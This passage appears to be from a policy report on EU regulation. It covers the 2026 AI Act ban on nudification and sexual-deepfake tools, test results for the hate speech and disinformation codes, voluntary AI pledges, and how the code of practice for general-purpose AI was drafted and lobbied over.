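The first demands for a ban came from Parliament. On 8 January 2026 the liberal group Renew Europe wrote to the Commission's president, and one of its members called for a ban (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026, *Grok’s AI porn must stop*). A week later 57 members, from the centre-right to the far left, asked the Commission to ban nudification apps under the AI Act (MLex, 2026, *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act*). Kim van Sparrentak, the Dutch Green who led the initiative, argued that enforcement after the harm has occurred was inadequate given its scale (CADE, *EU lawmakers urge ban on AI nudification apps after Grok controversy*).

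The Commission was hesitant about a ban. European Newsroom's *Nudification blocks the EU’s struggle for more safety online* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told Parliament in January that the Commission was considering one. But Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* describes a written answer in which she found existing laws sufficient to ensure a degree of compliance. Parliament's lead negotiators also left a ban out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*.

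The ban advanced because a suitable bill was already under way. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the 2026 amendment, mainly to delay and simplify other parts of the Act. France and Spain wanted the bill to include the ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the bill without it, The Next Web reported. Governments added the ban to the Council's position on 10 March 2026, and the centre-right and centre-left groups in Parliament agreed on their own version the next day. Parliament endorsed its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45. DPA's *EU agrees to ban AI tools for non-consensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026) reported that negotiators for the two institutions reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament's final vote, on 16 June, was 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules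 on artificial intelligence* (2026). Both votes were on the whole package, so they are weak evidence of support for the ban itself.

Four months from the first letter to a deal is very fast for EU legislation. The bill had a deadline of 2 August 2026, when the original high-risk rules would otherwise have applied. Without such a bill, supporters would have needed a separate proposal from the Commission, which was not convinced. The episode therefore does not show that Parliament and the Council can add bans this quickly whenever a new harm appears.

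The AI Act has a review procedure that can be used to identify such harms, but it played little part in the ban. Article 112(1), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 112*, requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the lists of bans and high-risk uses need amending, and to submit its findings to Parliament and the Council. The Commission missed the first deadline, in August 2025, and the 57 members reminded it of this in their letter. It issued its first report in May 2026, after Parliament and the Council had written the ban into their positions. A review completed on time would have come before Grok's new feature, but it could still have identified the problem, because DeepNude, an app that undressed women in photographs, had appeared in 2019.

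The lawmakers nonetheless learned from evidence. After public counts of the images were published, they added a new duty for AI companies to a bill designed to lighten those companies' duties, which is hard to explain as regulatory capture.

### What the text prohibits

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two points to Article 5(1). Point (ba) covers realistic images, videos, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person engaged in sexually explicit activities. The material is lawful only if that person has freely given specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as an older directive defines it. It has no exception for consent, but it exempts people with a lawful reason under national law, such as police investigators or testers who check a system's safeguards.

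Point (ba) does not apply to cartoonish pictures or to edits that leave the exposure unchanged, such as a new background. It also does not apply to realistic pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered, so a tool that puts a colleague in a bikini may humiliate her without breaking the ban. This last limit matters because X's own restrictions, as CADE describes them, concerned edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

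Article 5(1a) sets separate tests for providers and deployers. A provider breaches the ban by putting a system on the market or into service in either of two cases:

- generating such material is the system's intended purpose;
- such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

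A deployer breaches the ban only by using a system for the purpose of generating such material. Accidental output does not count.

### Three products under the test

The purpose of a dedicated undressing app is enough to bring it under the ban. If the seller argues that customers want pictures of themselves, then under recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, there should be a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A box ticked by the uploader would be unlikely to meet that standard.

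It is less clear whether the ban applies to the app's users. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that it covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. A photographer who uses an app to make nude pictures of clients and sells them therefore breaks the ban, while a pupil who undresses a classmate's photograph probably does not and would have to answer under criminal or privacy law.

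A provider whose general image generator is protected only by a list of forbidden words would have to do more. After the Grok affair, it could hardly call images that undress people unforeseeable. If ordinary users repeatedly get such images by rephrasing their requests, the outcome is also reproducible, and under recital 12, providers should anticipate such workarounds. The provider could, for example, remove sexual images from the training data, train the model to refuse, check images before users see them and act on complaints. Limiting the feature to paying subscribers, as xAI first did, would not be enough, since subscribers could still make the images. An advertising agency that uses the same generator for pictures of shoes does not breach the ban, however poor the filters are.

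Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, are harder to judge. Suppose a developer releases an image generator that blocks requests to undress people, and a user retrains it on pornography until it no longer does. If the retraining counts as a "significant technical modification", the developer is not responsible. A user who then publishes the altered version as an undressing tool becomes the provider of a system with a prohibited purpose. The law does not define a significant modification. Retraining on thousands of images probably qualifies, and deleting the line of code that switches on a filter probably does not. A small add-on file that anyone can download and install is a less clear case.

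The duty to correct misuse is also weaker for these models. A developer cannot update copies on other people's computers, and recital 12 allows for this: corrective measures are to be judged in light of how the developer released the system. Shultz and colleagues wanted the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models, as well as "gateway" sites that link to nudification tools. A site that only links to a tool may fall outside the ban because it neither supplies nor uses an AI system.

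### A ban that follows the state of the art

In Kaplow's terms, the purpose test is a rule and the safeguards test is an open norm. Recital 12 calls safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A filter that passes in 2026 may therefore fail in 2028 even if the law stays the same. Lawmakers understood the harm but could not predict the engineering, and they dealt with both in one prohibition. This makes bans and adjustable rules less separate than the theory behind the AI Act's mix suggests.

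The main argument for this drafting is proportionality. A model that can draw realistic bodies can usually be made to draw naked ones, so banning the capability itself would cover most image generators, including tools for medical simulation. Recital 12 therefore leaves providers free to develop the capability. In recital 14, the European Union's lawmakers accept that the ban restricts free expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but defend it as closely tailored. The ban concerns realistic depictions of identifiable people without their consent, and requires only "reasonable and adequate" measures for systems with other purposes. An absolute duty would expose a careful provider to a fine of 7% of turnover because one user found a trick nobody foresaw. A fixed list of safeguards would avoid that problem but would soon be out of date.

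The drawback is uncertainty about how effective the safeguards must be. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital allows ones that sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A filter that stops 99% of attempts would still let 10,000 images through if users made a million attempts. Neither the article nor the recital settles whether that is good enough.

Critics can also object that the wording lets companies define what is adequate. The largest developers build many of the filters, so their practice will strongly influence the state of the art, and they have a reason to present an affordable level of protection as the best available. The recital limits this danger by requiring safeguards to be effective and also to match what others do. But someone has to measure whether they work, and the provider holds most of the data, so outside tests like those of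 AI Forensics, which exposed the gaps in Grok's restrictions, are important.

Companies may have lobbied for the qualification, but the public record of the negotiations contains no proof that they wrote it. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Parliament and the Council had both limited the ban to systems without adequate safeguards before they began negotiating with each other. Companies have another opportunity to influence what counts as adequate while the guidelines are drafted.

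### The first days of application

As with the original bans, companies had to comply before those guidelines were final. The Commission opened a consultation on a draft on 2 December, which runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

National authorities are the main enforcers, as Kitson notes, but the AI Office handles Grok because xAI also makes its underlying model. The maximum fine may be modest for makers of dedicated apps. Under the lower ceiling for small firms, one with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €140,000. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, points out that companies just above the small-firm limit don't get a lower ceiling under this ban. Shultz and colleagues warn that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU, where even a modest fine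 may be hard to collect.

Cutting off the apps' access to customers may therefore achieve more than fines. Stanciuc reports that on the first day the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how nudification apps reach users through their services and what they have done about it. It did so under the Digital Services Act, which applies to the platforms whether or not they make the apps. But under recital 32 of the amendment, authorities need the company's agreement to use information from an inquiry under one of the two laws to enforce the other. The platforms' answers may help get apps removed, but the AI Office cannot use them as evidence for a fine under the new ban without that agreement.

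## Early voluntary codes on hate speech, disinformation and AI

Before the AI Act, the EU asked online platforms to sign voluntary codes on hate speech, in 2016, and disinformation, in 2018. Both codes later became part of the Digital Services Act. The two voluntary arrangements for AI are looser. The Commission launched the AI Pact, a set of pledges, in 2024, and Article 95 of the AI Act encourages companies to write codes of conduct. The platform codes are old enough to show whether companies keep voluntary promises, and how they respond when those promises come closer to being legally binding.

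### The hate speech code and its test reports

Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft and YouTube agreed the three-page hate speech code with the Commission in May 2016. National criminal law already prohibited incitement to hatred, but no EU law set a deadline for platforms to review complaints. The companies promised to review most complaints within 24 hours and to remove illegal posts. Eight more services had joined by 2022, including Instagram and TikTok.

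The Commission added a test to give the companies a reason to keep their word. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes how it worked. For about six weeks, civil society groups looked for posts they considered illegal and reported them as ordinary users would. If a platform ignored a report, they sent it again through a channel reserved for organisations the platform recognised as "trusted flaggers". They recorded each response and passed the data to the Commission, which published the results. Twelve organisations took part in the first round and 36 in the seventh.

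The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022), its factsheet on the seventh round, gives the share of reported posts that each company removed. Three platforms have results for every round:

| Results published | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 28.3% | 48.5% | 19.1% |
| May 2017 | 66.5% | 66% | 37.4% |
| January 2018 | 79.8% | 75% | 45.7% |
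| February 2019 | 82.4% | 85.4% | 43.5% |
| June 2020 | 87.6% | 79.7% | 35.9% |
| October 2021 | 70.2% | 58.8% | 49.8% |
| November 2022 | 69.1% | 90.4% | 45.4% |

The average removal rate across all companies rose from 28% in 2016 to 71% in 2020, and the share of reports reviewed within 24 hours rose from 40% to 90%, EUbusiness reported. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, called the code a "success story", according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes EU Code of Conduct on countering illegal #HateSpeech online* (2020). The average removal rate then fell to 62.5% in 2021 and was 63.6% in 2022, while the share of reports reviewed within 24 hours fell to 81% and then to 64.4%. Every company still met the target, which was only to review a majority of reports within 24 hours.

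The factsheet does not explain the fall. Individual companies' results also vary a lot between rounds. YouTube's removal rate rose from 58.8% to 90.4% in a single year, so one round is weak evidence of how a company usually behaves.

A removal rate covers only the posts that the groups reported, so it does not measure how much hate speech a platform carries or how much goes unreported. It also depends on the groups' own judgement of what is illegal, and in 2022 Facebook disagreed with them about 15.5% of the posts. The test does not count lawful posts that a platform wrongly deletes, so a company that deleted every reported post would score 100%. Because the posts that stayed up may not have been the lawful ones, the 71% average cannot show that platforms respected freedom of expression, although the Commission took it as a sign of this in 2020.

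The groups themselves doubted that the tests showed how the platforms normally behaved. The Commission told companies roughly when a round would take place. "No one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during a round, one participant told Michalon. In his 2022 survey, 23 groups rated how well the official results represented the platforms' regular conduct, and the average was 2.74 out of 5.

From 2018, several coalitions ran their own EU-funded tests outside the official weeks. In the first "shadow" round of 2021, companies did worse on most measures than in the official rounds. The shadow round covered only five countries, which may explain part of the gap. Another project found that platforms reviewed 98% of reports from Estonia and 2% of those from Romania. A third project, sCAN, gives better evidence because largely the same groups collected the data in its own tests and in the official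 rounds. It too found that most platforms removed posts faster during the official rounds.

Even within the official rounds, the removal rate in 2022 was 25.4 percentage points higher for reports sent through the trusted channel than for reports from apparently ordinary users. The improvement after 2016 was probably real, since companies had to build the staff and tools to respond at all. But the published rates overstate how often a report from a member of the public would lead to removal.

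### The 2025 revision of the hate speech code

In March 2023 the Commission and the platforms began to rewrite the code to fit the Digital Services Act. The Commission then called off that year's official testing round. An official told Michalon that the revision was the reason, while a member of a civil society group said the Commission had not wanted to put extra pressure on companies during negotiations. The next official round was not held until November 2025. In 2023 and 2024 the Commission paid the International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), an association of civil society groups, to run shadow rounds instead.

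The groups repeatedly asked to join the talks, but the Commission did not invite them, although Article 45 of the Digital Services Act provides for civil society to take part in drawing up codes. The regulated companies renegotiated their commitments in private, after the official measurements had stopped. A separate channel like this makes capture more plausible, though it does not prove that the companies got weaker terms.

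The revised code became a recognised code under the Digital Services Act on 20 January 2025. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) explains that, as a result, an independent auditor must check every year whether seven of the 12 signatories keep their commitments. These seven are very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission also uses the code as a benchmark when it judges whether they manage the risks of their services properly. The main target has not changed since 2016. It is still to review a majority of reports within 24 hours, although the companies had already reached 90% in 2020.

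In the first test of the revised code, 41 groups and public bodies sent 3,356 reports. Platforms reviewed 57.7% of them within 24 hours and removed 60.6% of the content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026). The Commission warns against comparing these figures with those from earlier rounds, because the method has changed. All the tested platforms except X said that a significant share of the reports were disputed or mistaken, often because the sender had used the wrong channel.

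Platforms varied widely around the average. INACH (2026), which coordinated the test, published results from its own part of it, which covered more than 2,000 cases. In these data, Instagram reviewed 82% of reports within a day and YouTube reviewed 20%. For 74% of the reports to YouTube, the groups saw no sign of a review, though YouTube may have reviewed some of these without telling them. INACH still found better results than in the shadow round a year earlier. Its members also reported that X often blocked a post in one country and left it visible elsewhere, so a post counted as "removed" may still be visible in other countries.

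The gap between how platforms handle reports from experts and from the public has not closed either. digiQ, a Slovak group, found that platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content it reported through expert channels. Ordinary users waited a median of 41 days for Facebook to review their reports, according to INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*.

### The disinformation code, from self-regulation to audit

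Disinformation is harder to regulate than hate speech because most false statements are legal. The first disinformation code, in 2018, was pure self-regulation. Platforms and advertisers agreed on their own standards, and critics objected that nobody could enforce them. After the Commission called for a stronger code, the signatories adopted a new one in 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 more specific measures. Each company chose which to accept, and large platforms had to report twice a year on what they had done, using common indicators.

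Twitter left the disinformation code in May 2023, about three months before the Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms. It no longer had to report under the code, but it still had to comply with the Act, which applies to platforms whether or not they sign a code.

Several outside assessments cover the companies that stayed in the code. The European Digital Media Observatory's (EDMO) *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) examined what Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok reported about seven services for the first half of 2024. Most of them were struggling to meet their fact-checking commitments, according to Agence Europe's *EDMO doubts whether major platforms are really committed to EU Code*.

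Botan (2026), in *Accountability in name only*, compared such reports with a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries. She graded each company on its commitments to cooperate with fact-checkers, use their work and give them data. No company was graded above "partial" on any commitment. Microsoft was graded "low" on all three, and only TikTok was graded above "low" on data.

The fact-checkers described 50 agreements, of which 36 were with Facebook and Instagram and none with LinkedIn. They rated their experience with Meta and Google as good or fair, and with TikTok as poor. Their most common complaint was that they never learned what a platform did with their work. A fact-checker might label a video false and never find out whether TikTok showed it to fewer people.

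A "low" grade often means only that a company's report lacked detail. But the code asked companies to report in enough detail for others to check, so the missing detail is itself a failure to comply. The poor marks for TikTok rest on four agreements, and fact-checkers have an interest in better terms. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network reached a similar verdict on the second half of 2024. In *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), it added that some platforms were formally abandoning commitments they had ignored for years.

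### What platforms dropped before recognition

On 22 January 2025, the Commission published the platforms' revised lists of commitments, three weeks before it endorsed the disinformation code under the Digital Services Act. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) counted the measures that each of 11 services had accepted. The total fell by 31%, from 855 in 2022 to 586. Measures to support fact-checking fell from 73 to 26, those on political advertising from 105 to 47, and those to support researchers from 82 to 39. Measures on taking part in the code's task force fell only from 66 to 63, but those on monitoring the code fell from 145 to 111.

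Google's advertising service and TikTok account for 48 of the 269 lost measures because they left the whole chapter on political advertising, saying they do not allow political ads. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* argues that a platform with such a ban should still publish how it enforces it, since political actors got round TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections. Every platform also dropped a promise to fund an independent body to vet researchers who want data. That withdrawal is easier to defend, because the Digital Services Act gives national regulators their own vetting role.

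The reasons LinkedIn and Google gave for leaving fact-checking are weaker. LinkedIn called the measures disproportionate to its risk profile, yet in its own risk assessment it rated election misinformation as a high risk and listed work with outside fact-checkers among its remedies. Google said that Search and YouTube had other ways to help users judge accuracy, but did not name them in the document.

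Meta kept most of its fact-checking commitments while reserving the right to review them. TikTok kept some on condition that similar services did the same. Conditional commitments can collapse quickly, because one large company's withdrawal gives others a reason to withdraw.

Recognition took effect on 1 July 2025. As with the hate speech code, the largest platforms must now undergo a yearly audit of the commitments they have accepted. If the auditor finds fault, the company has one month to act on the recommendations and report back, according to Democracy Reporting International. Following the code can count as reducing the risks that the Digital Services Act requires these platforms to manage. If a platform refuses to take part without a valid explanation, the Commission may hold this against it.

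The code is still voluntary. Asked about Meta, an EU official admitted that "we cannot force them to stay" and that signing gives no "presumption of innocence", according to the Daily Tribune (2025). Breaking a commitment does not in itself breach the Digital Services Act. The Commission would have to show that the platform had failed in its legal duty to manage risks, and could use the broken commitment only as evidence. The audit covers only the commitments a company has signed. EFCSN (2025) points out that by leaving the fact-checking chapter in January, YouTube could avoid an audit of how well it had kept those commitments.

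### Pledges on AI

The AI Pact is meant to get companies to prepare for the AI Act before its duties apply. All signatories promise to adopt a strategy for governing their use of AI, identify systems likely to count as high-risk, and teach their staff about AI. More than half have made further pledges, for example on human oversight or labelling deepfakes. The AI Office drafted the text and revised it after comments from companies and others.

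The AI Pact started on 25 September 2024 with 115 signatories, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Agence Europe's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories* reported that neither Meta nor the French developer Mistral had signed. The European Commission now lists more than 230 signatories, and the two companies are still not among them.

The number of signatories mainly measures interest in the Pact, and there is little evidence that they have kept their pledges. The Commission "invited" them to report publicly on their progress at an event in December 2025, a year after they had published their commitments, and it offers a video of testimonies from participants. There appears to be no published assessment that checks the pledges company by company, and nothing like the test reports for hate speech. The core pledges also take little effort. A bank subject to the high-risk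 rules would need a list of its high-risk systems anyway, so even perfect compliance with the pledges would not show that the Pact had changed what it did.

Article 95 of the AI Act has produced even less. It requires the AI Office and member states to encourage codes in which companies apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk. As of early December 2026, no such code seems to exist, although a trade association's code could have gone unnoticed because the Act does not require anyone to register one. Companies have little reason to adopt a code because it adds work and brings no legal advantage, and few will volunteer for requirements that even high-risk providers do not yet have to meet.

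A study of American pledges gives a better idea of how AI companies treat voluntary commitments. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House on matters such as safety testing and security. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each company and indicator, two researchers separately looked for evidence in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed in 76% of cases and settled the rest with their co-authors.

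The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple signed about a year after most of the others. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy.

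A zero means the researchers found no public proof, so a company with strong but secret security would also score zero. Some high scores meant little, because companies that make no images or audio passed the indicators on watermarking them. The study also has no baseline from before the pledges, so it cannot show whether companies did anything because of them. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, a flaw the AI Pact shares.

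### Whether codes lead to law or hold it up

The platform codes did help prepare for later legislation. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article about the later code for general-purpose models, traces the EU's acceptance of such codes from the 2016 hate speech code through both disinformation codes to the Digital Services Act. A Commission official has said that cooperation with civil society under the hate speech code inspired the Digital Services Act's rule on including such groups. The codes also gave lawmakers and regulators information they could not get elsewhere. Platforms' reports under the disinformation code were the only source of figures on how many researchers had requested data under the Act and how many had received it. The law mostly adopted procedures of this kind, for cooperation and reporting. The disinformation code's text became stricter in 2022, but platforms accepted fewer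 of its measures before it was recognised under the Digital Services Act, and the hate speech code's main target stayed the same.

It is harder to tell whether codes delay legislation, because nobody can observe an EU that never had them. The Digital Services Act came into force in November 2022, six years after the hate speech code. Germany legislated faster, although its justice ministry had formed a similar task force with Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The ministry paid a youth protection organisation to test the platforms, with the last round in early 2017, and later that year parliament passed a law with heavy fines for platforms that mishandle complaints about illegal posts. A voluntary scheme therefore need not hold up a law, and published test results may help to justify one. But the German case suggests that the EU could have acted sooner.

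There is firmer evidence that companies leave when obligations tighten. Twitter's exit and the cuts of January 2025 both came shortly before new legal consequences. The timing is not conclusive, because in January 2025 Meta also announced the end of its American fact-checking programme, and a new American administration hostile to EU platform rules took office. The hate speech code became part of the Digital Services Act that month and brought the same yearly audits, yet all 12 signatories stayed, including X.

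One likely reason companies stayed in the hate speech code is that leaving would have gained them little. Hate speech is illegal with or without a code, and the Digital Services Act obliges platforms to deal with reports of illegal content. Disinformation is mostly legal, so a company that drops a promise to work with fact-checkers avoids a real cost. The 24-hour target in the hate speech code was also undemanding, which may have persuaded companies to stay, and it is hard to tell how much each reason mattered. If the first reason is right, the AI Act's codes of practice should keep their signatories better than the disinformation code did, because a company that refuses to sign still has to meet the legal duty that the code covers.

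## Drafting the code of practice for general-purpose AI

When work began on the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act were already due to bind providers of new models from 2 August 2025, but it was still unclear what they required in practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code in a little over nine months. About 1,000 participants commented, and the companies that would have to follow the code lobbied heavily.

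### Why the Act leaves the detail to a code

Articles 53 and 55 are broadly worded. On copyright, Article 53 requires only a policy for complying with EU law. Article 55 covers models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The article calls for tests "reflecting the state of the art" but does not list the risks, name the tests or define an unacceptable level of risk.

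In EU product law, harmonised standards normally supply such details. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) predicts that the European standards bodies will need up to three years to write the Act's technical standards. Article 56 allowed nine months for the code, until 2 May 2025. When the experts finished it, the Commission had not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models.

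### What signing does in law

Under Article 53(4), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that it complies. A provider that does not sign the code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". For example, if two companies test whether their models could help someone build biological weapons, and only one has signed, the signatory can show that it followed the code's method, while the other has to explain its own method and persuade the Commission that it is good enough. The Commission has said that it will mainly check whether signatories keep to the code, and that other providers may receive more requests for information. It can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

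Signing the code gives a company less protection than following a harmonised standard. Article 53(4) reserves the presumption of conformity for companies that follow such a standard, although *The AI Act's GPAI Code* describes signatories of an adequate code as having it. The drafts of the code stated that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office could therefore find that a signatory followed every measure in the code and still failed to control a serious risk.

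A code also needs official backing. Under Article 56(6) as enacted in 2024, the AI Office and the AI Board assess whether the code covers the legal duties and publish their conclusion. The 2026 amendment changed this provision. The Commission can also give a code "general validity", a term the Act does not define. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* compares it to a German practice in which the state extends a collective wage agreement to a whole industry, so that employers who stayed out of the negotiations gain no advantage. On that reading, a company could no longer choose another way to comply once a code had general validity.

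Under Article 56(9), the Commission could impose common rules if nobody finished a code by 2 August 2025 or the AI Office found it inadequate. Companies that blocked the code therefore risked getting rules they had less chance to influence, which is the kind of threat that Héritier and Eckert describe. But the Commission did not have to act, and by 2025 it had promised to cut red tape and make Europe a leading AI continent. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counted this change of priorities among the challenges facing the code. Companies had reason to doubt that the Commission would write harsher rules than the experts, which weakened the threat.

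### From the first plenary to the final text

The AI Office invited participants in July 2024 and received 427 submissions to its first consultation. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening online meeting on 30 September, including model developers, businesses that build on the models, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted nearly 400 approved organisations.

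The Office appointed 13 unpaid chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. It selected them for expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Most worked at institutions outside the EU. They led four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered assessing systemic risks, reducing them by technical means and managing them within the company.

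Standards committees must seek consensus, but the code's chairs were free to write a rule that most participants opposed. The rule would have legal effect only if companies signed the code and the AI Office and the Board found it adequate, so a draft that every large developer refused to sign would have achieved little.

The drafting moved quickly. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) appeared on 14 November, and participants had two weeks to comment on its 36 pages. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed on 19 December, with 66 pages and a comment deadline of 15 January. It acknowledged that there had not been time to consider everything. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came out on 11 March, about a month late, and the chairs accepted comments until 30 March.

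The legal deadline of 2 May passed without a final version. According to *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025), by the publishers' association STM, the AI Office explained that it wanted to "prioritise extended feedback cycles as requested by all stakeholders". The Commission received and published the final code on 10 July, in separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. On 1 August, one day before the duties began to apply, the AI Office and the Board published their assessments that the code was adequate. Most large Western developers signed at least part of it, but Meta refused.

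### Three provisions through four texts

| Text | Risks that every signatory must treat as systemic | Outside evaluation before release | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination | "Sufficient" independent testing | Check datasets from third parties; ensure lawful access to works; obey opt-outs; take reasonable measures to avoid pirated sources |
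| Second draft, December 2024 | Five: automated research becomes part of losing human oversight | Only if the company cannot show that the model adds no risk beyond those on the market, or lacks the expertise to judge | More detailed checks, but several duties become "reasonable and proportionate efforts" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four: discrimination becomes optional | Required unless the model counts as sufficiently safe | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain information about datasets |
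| Final code, July 2025 | The same four, with a duty to analyse whether other risks are systemic | Required unless the model is "similarly safe" to a compliant one or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator | Main duties on access and opt-outs cover web crawling |

The dispute over systemic risks centred on discrimination. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, asked the chairs to delete "illegal" from the first draft's entry on discrimination, partly because EU equality law does not protect people on every relevant ground, such as socio-economic status. The chairs kept the word. Google and Microsoft then asked them to make discrimination an optional risk. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl in April 2025, found this request in identical wording in confidential papers from both companies. The third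 draft made this change, so a signatory would have to examine discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

The chairs explained that such risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as data protection law. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) replied that existing rules do not cover risks that come from the models themselves. The chairs were partly right, because a bank that uses a model to judge loan applications is using a high-risk system, for which the Act has separate requirements. But those requirements did not yet apply, and a bias in one model can affect hundreds of products built on it.

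Members of Parliament also objected. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports a letter in which they accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" a text that legislators had agreed. The final code addressed some of the criticism. According to Torchio and Goodgeri, it dropped the optional tier, and signatories must now systematically analyse whether other risks, such as major accidents, child sexual abuse material or harm to mental health, are systemic. The final code did not return discrimination to the group of risks that every signatory must treat as systemic, and Torchio and Goodgeri want a later revision to add it to the code's list.

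The first draft already had a two-tier list of risks, although critics traced it to the second. The first draft listed six compulsory risks and said that companies "may" identify others, including large-scale privacy infringements. The second draft had companies commit to considering these others, so its treatment of privacy, which critics saw as a downgrade, was slightly stronger than the first draft's.

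Companies won concessions on outside evaluation but failed to make it entirely voluntary. Some participants thought the first draft was too weak, while others wanted no requirement for outside evaluation at all. Developers told the chairs that few qualified evaluators existed and that compulsory testing could become a hidden system of official approval. The second draft addressed both concerns in an explanatory box. It limited testing to certain cases, let a company use its own staff if an early search for an evaluator failed, and left companies free to reject an evaluator's recommendations. It also protected evaluators by setting conditions such as sufficient access to the model, independence and the right to report results.

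The chairs also made a concession on timing. Under the first draft, companies were to send the AI Office their safety reports before making decisions, in particular before putting a new model on the market. Under the second, a report was due only at release. The final code kept the later deadline, which Torchio and Goodgeri consider dangerous because regulators may learn of a new capability too late. They also criticise the removal of a commitment to protect whistleblowers, although the Act separately applies the EU's whistleblower directive.

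Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* reported that industry bodies still called the third draft's external risk assessments "burdensome". The final code requires them anyway for new models with systemic risk, and gives evaluators free access to the most capable versions. The exception for "similarly safe" models could become a large loophole, though Torchio and Goodgeri suggest that it may not, because companies want to present each release as an advance on the last and would find it awkward to tell a regulator that little has changed.

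Copyright was the most disputed subject. EU law lets companies copy works to which they have lawful access for data mining, unless the rightsholder has reserved that use, for instance through instructions to web crawlers in a file called robots.txt. In all versions of the code, signatories commit to obeying those instructions. The disagreement was over the other copyright measures, especially those on datasets that a developer gets from someone else. The second draft called for assurances from the supplier or, failing that, an assessment based on the dataset's description and random samples from it. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would "reverse the burden of proof". The third draft replaced the fuller check with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

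Corporate Europe Observatory's second example is less convincing. The group says that a prohibition on infringing uses of a model became "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. But the second draft had a separate measure on output, under which developers promised only their "best efforts" to stop a model from reproducing works it was trained on. Compared with that measure, the promise weakened from best efforts to reasonable efforts, a smaller change than the group describes.

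Rightsholders did not win back what they had lost. Torchio and Goodgeri find that the final measures on access and opt-outs apply essentially to web crawling, and so leave out material such as users' posts on a developer's own platform. Copyright law still covers those sources, and a company that downloads pirated books can be sued whatever the code says, but writers complain that they cannot sue without knowing which books a company used. Torchio and Goodgeri do, however, read the final text as still requiring developers to show that they respect copyright, the burden that Google and Microsoft had opposed.

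### The case that companies captured the process

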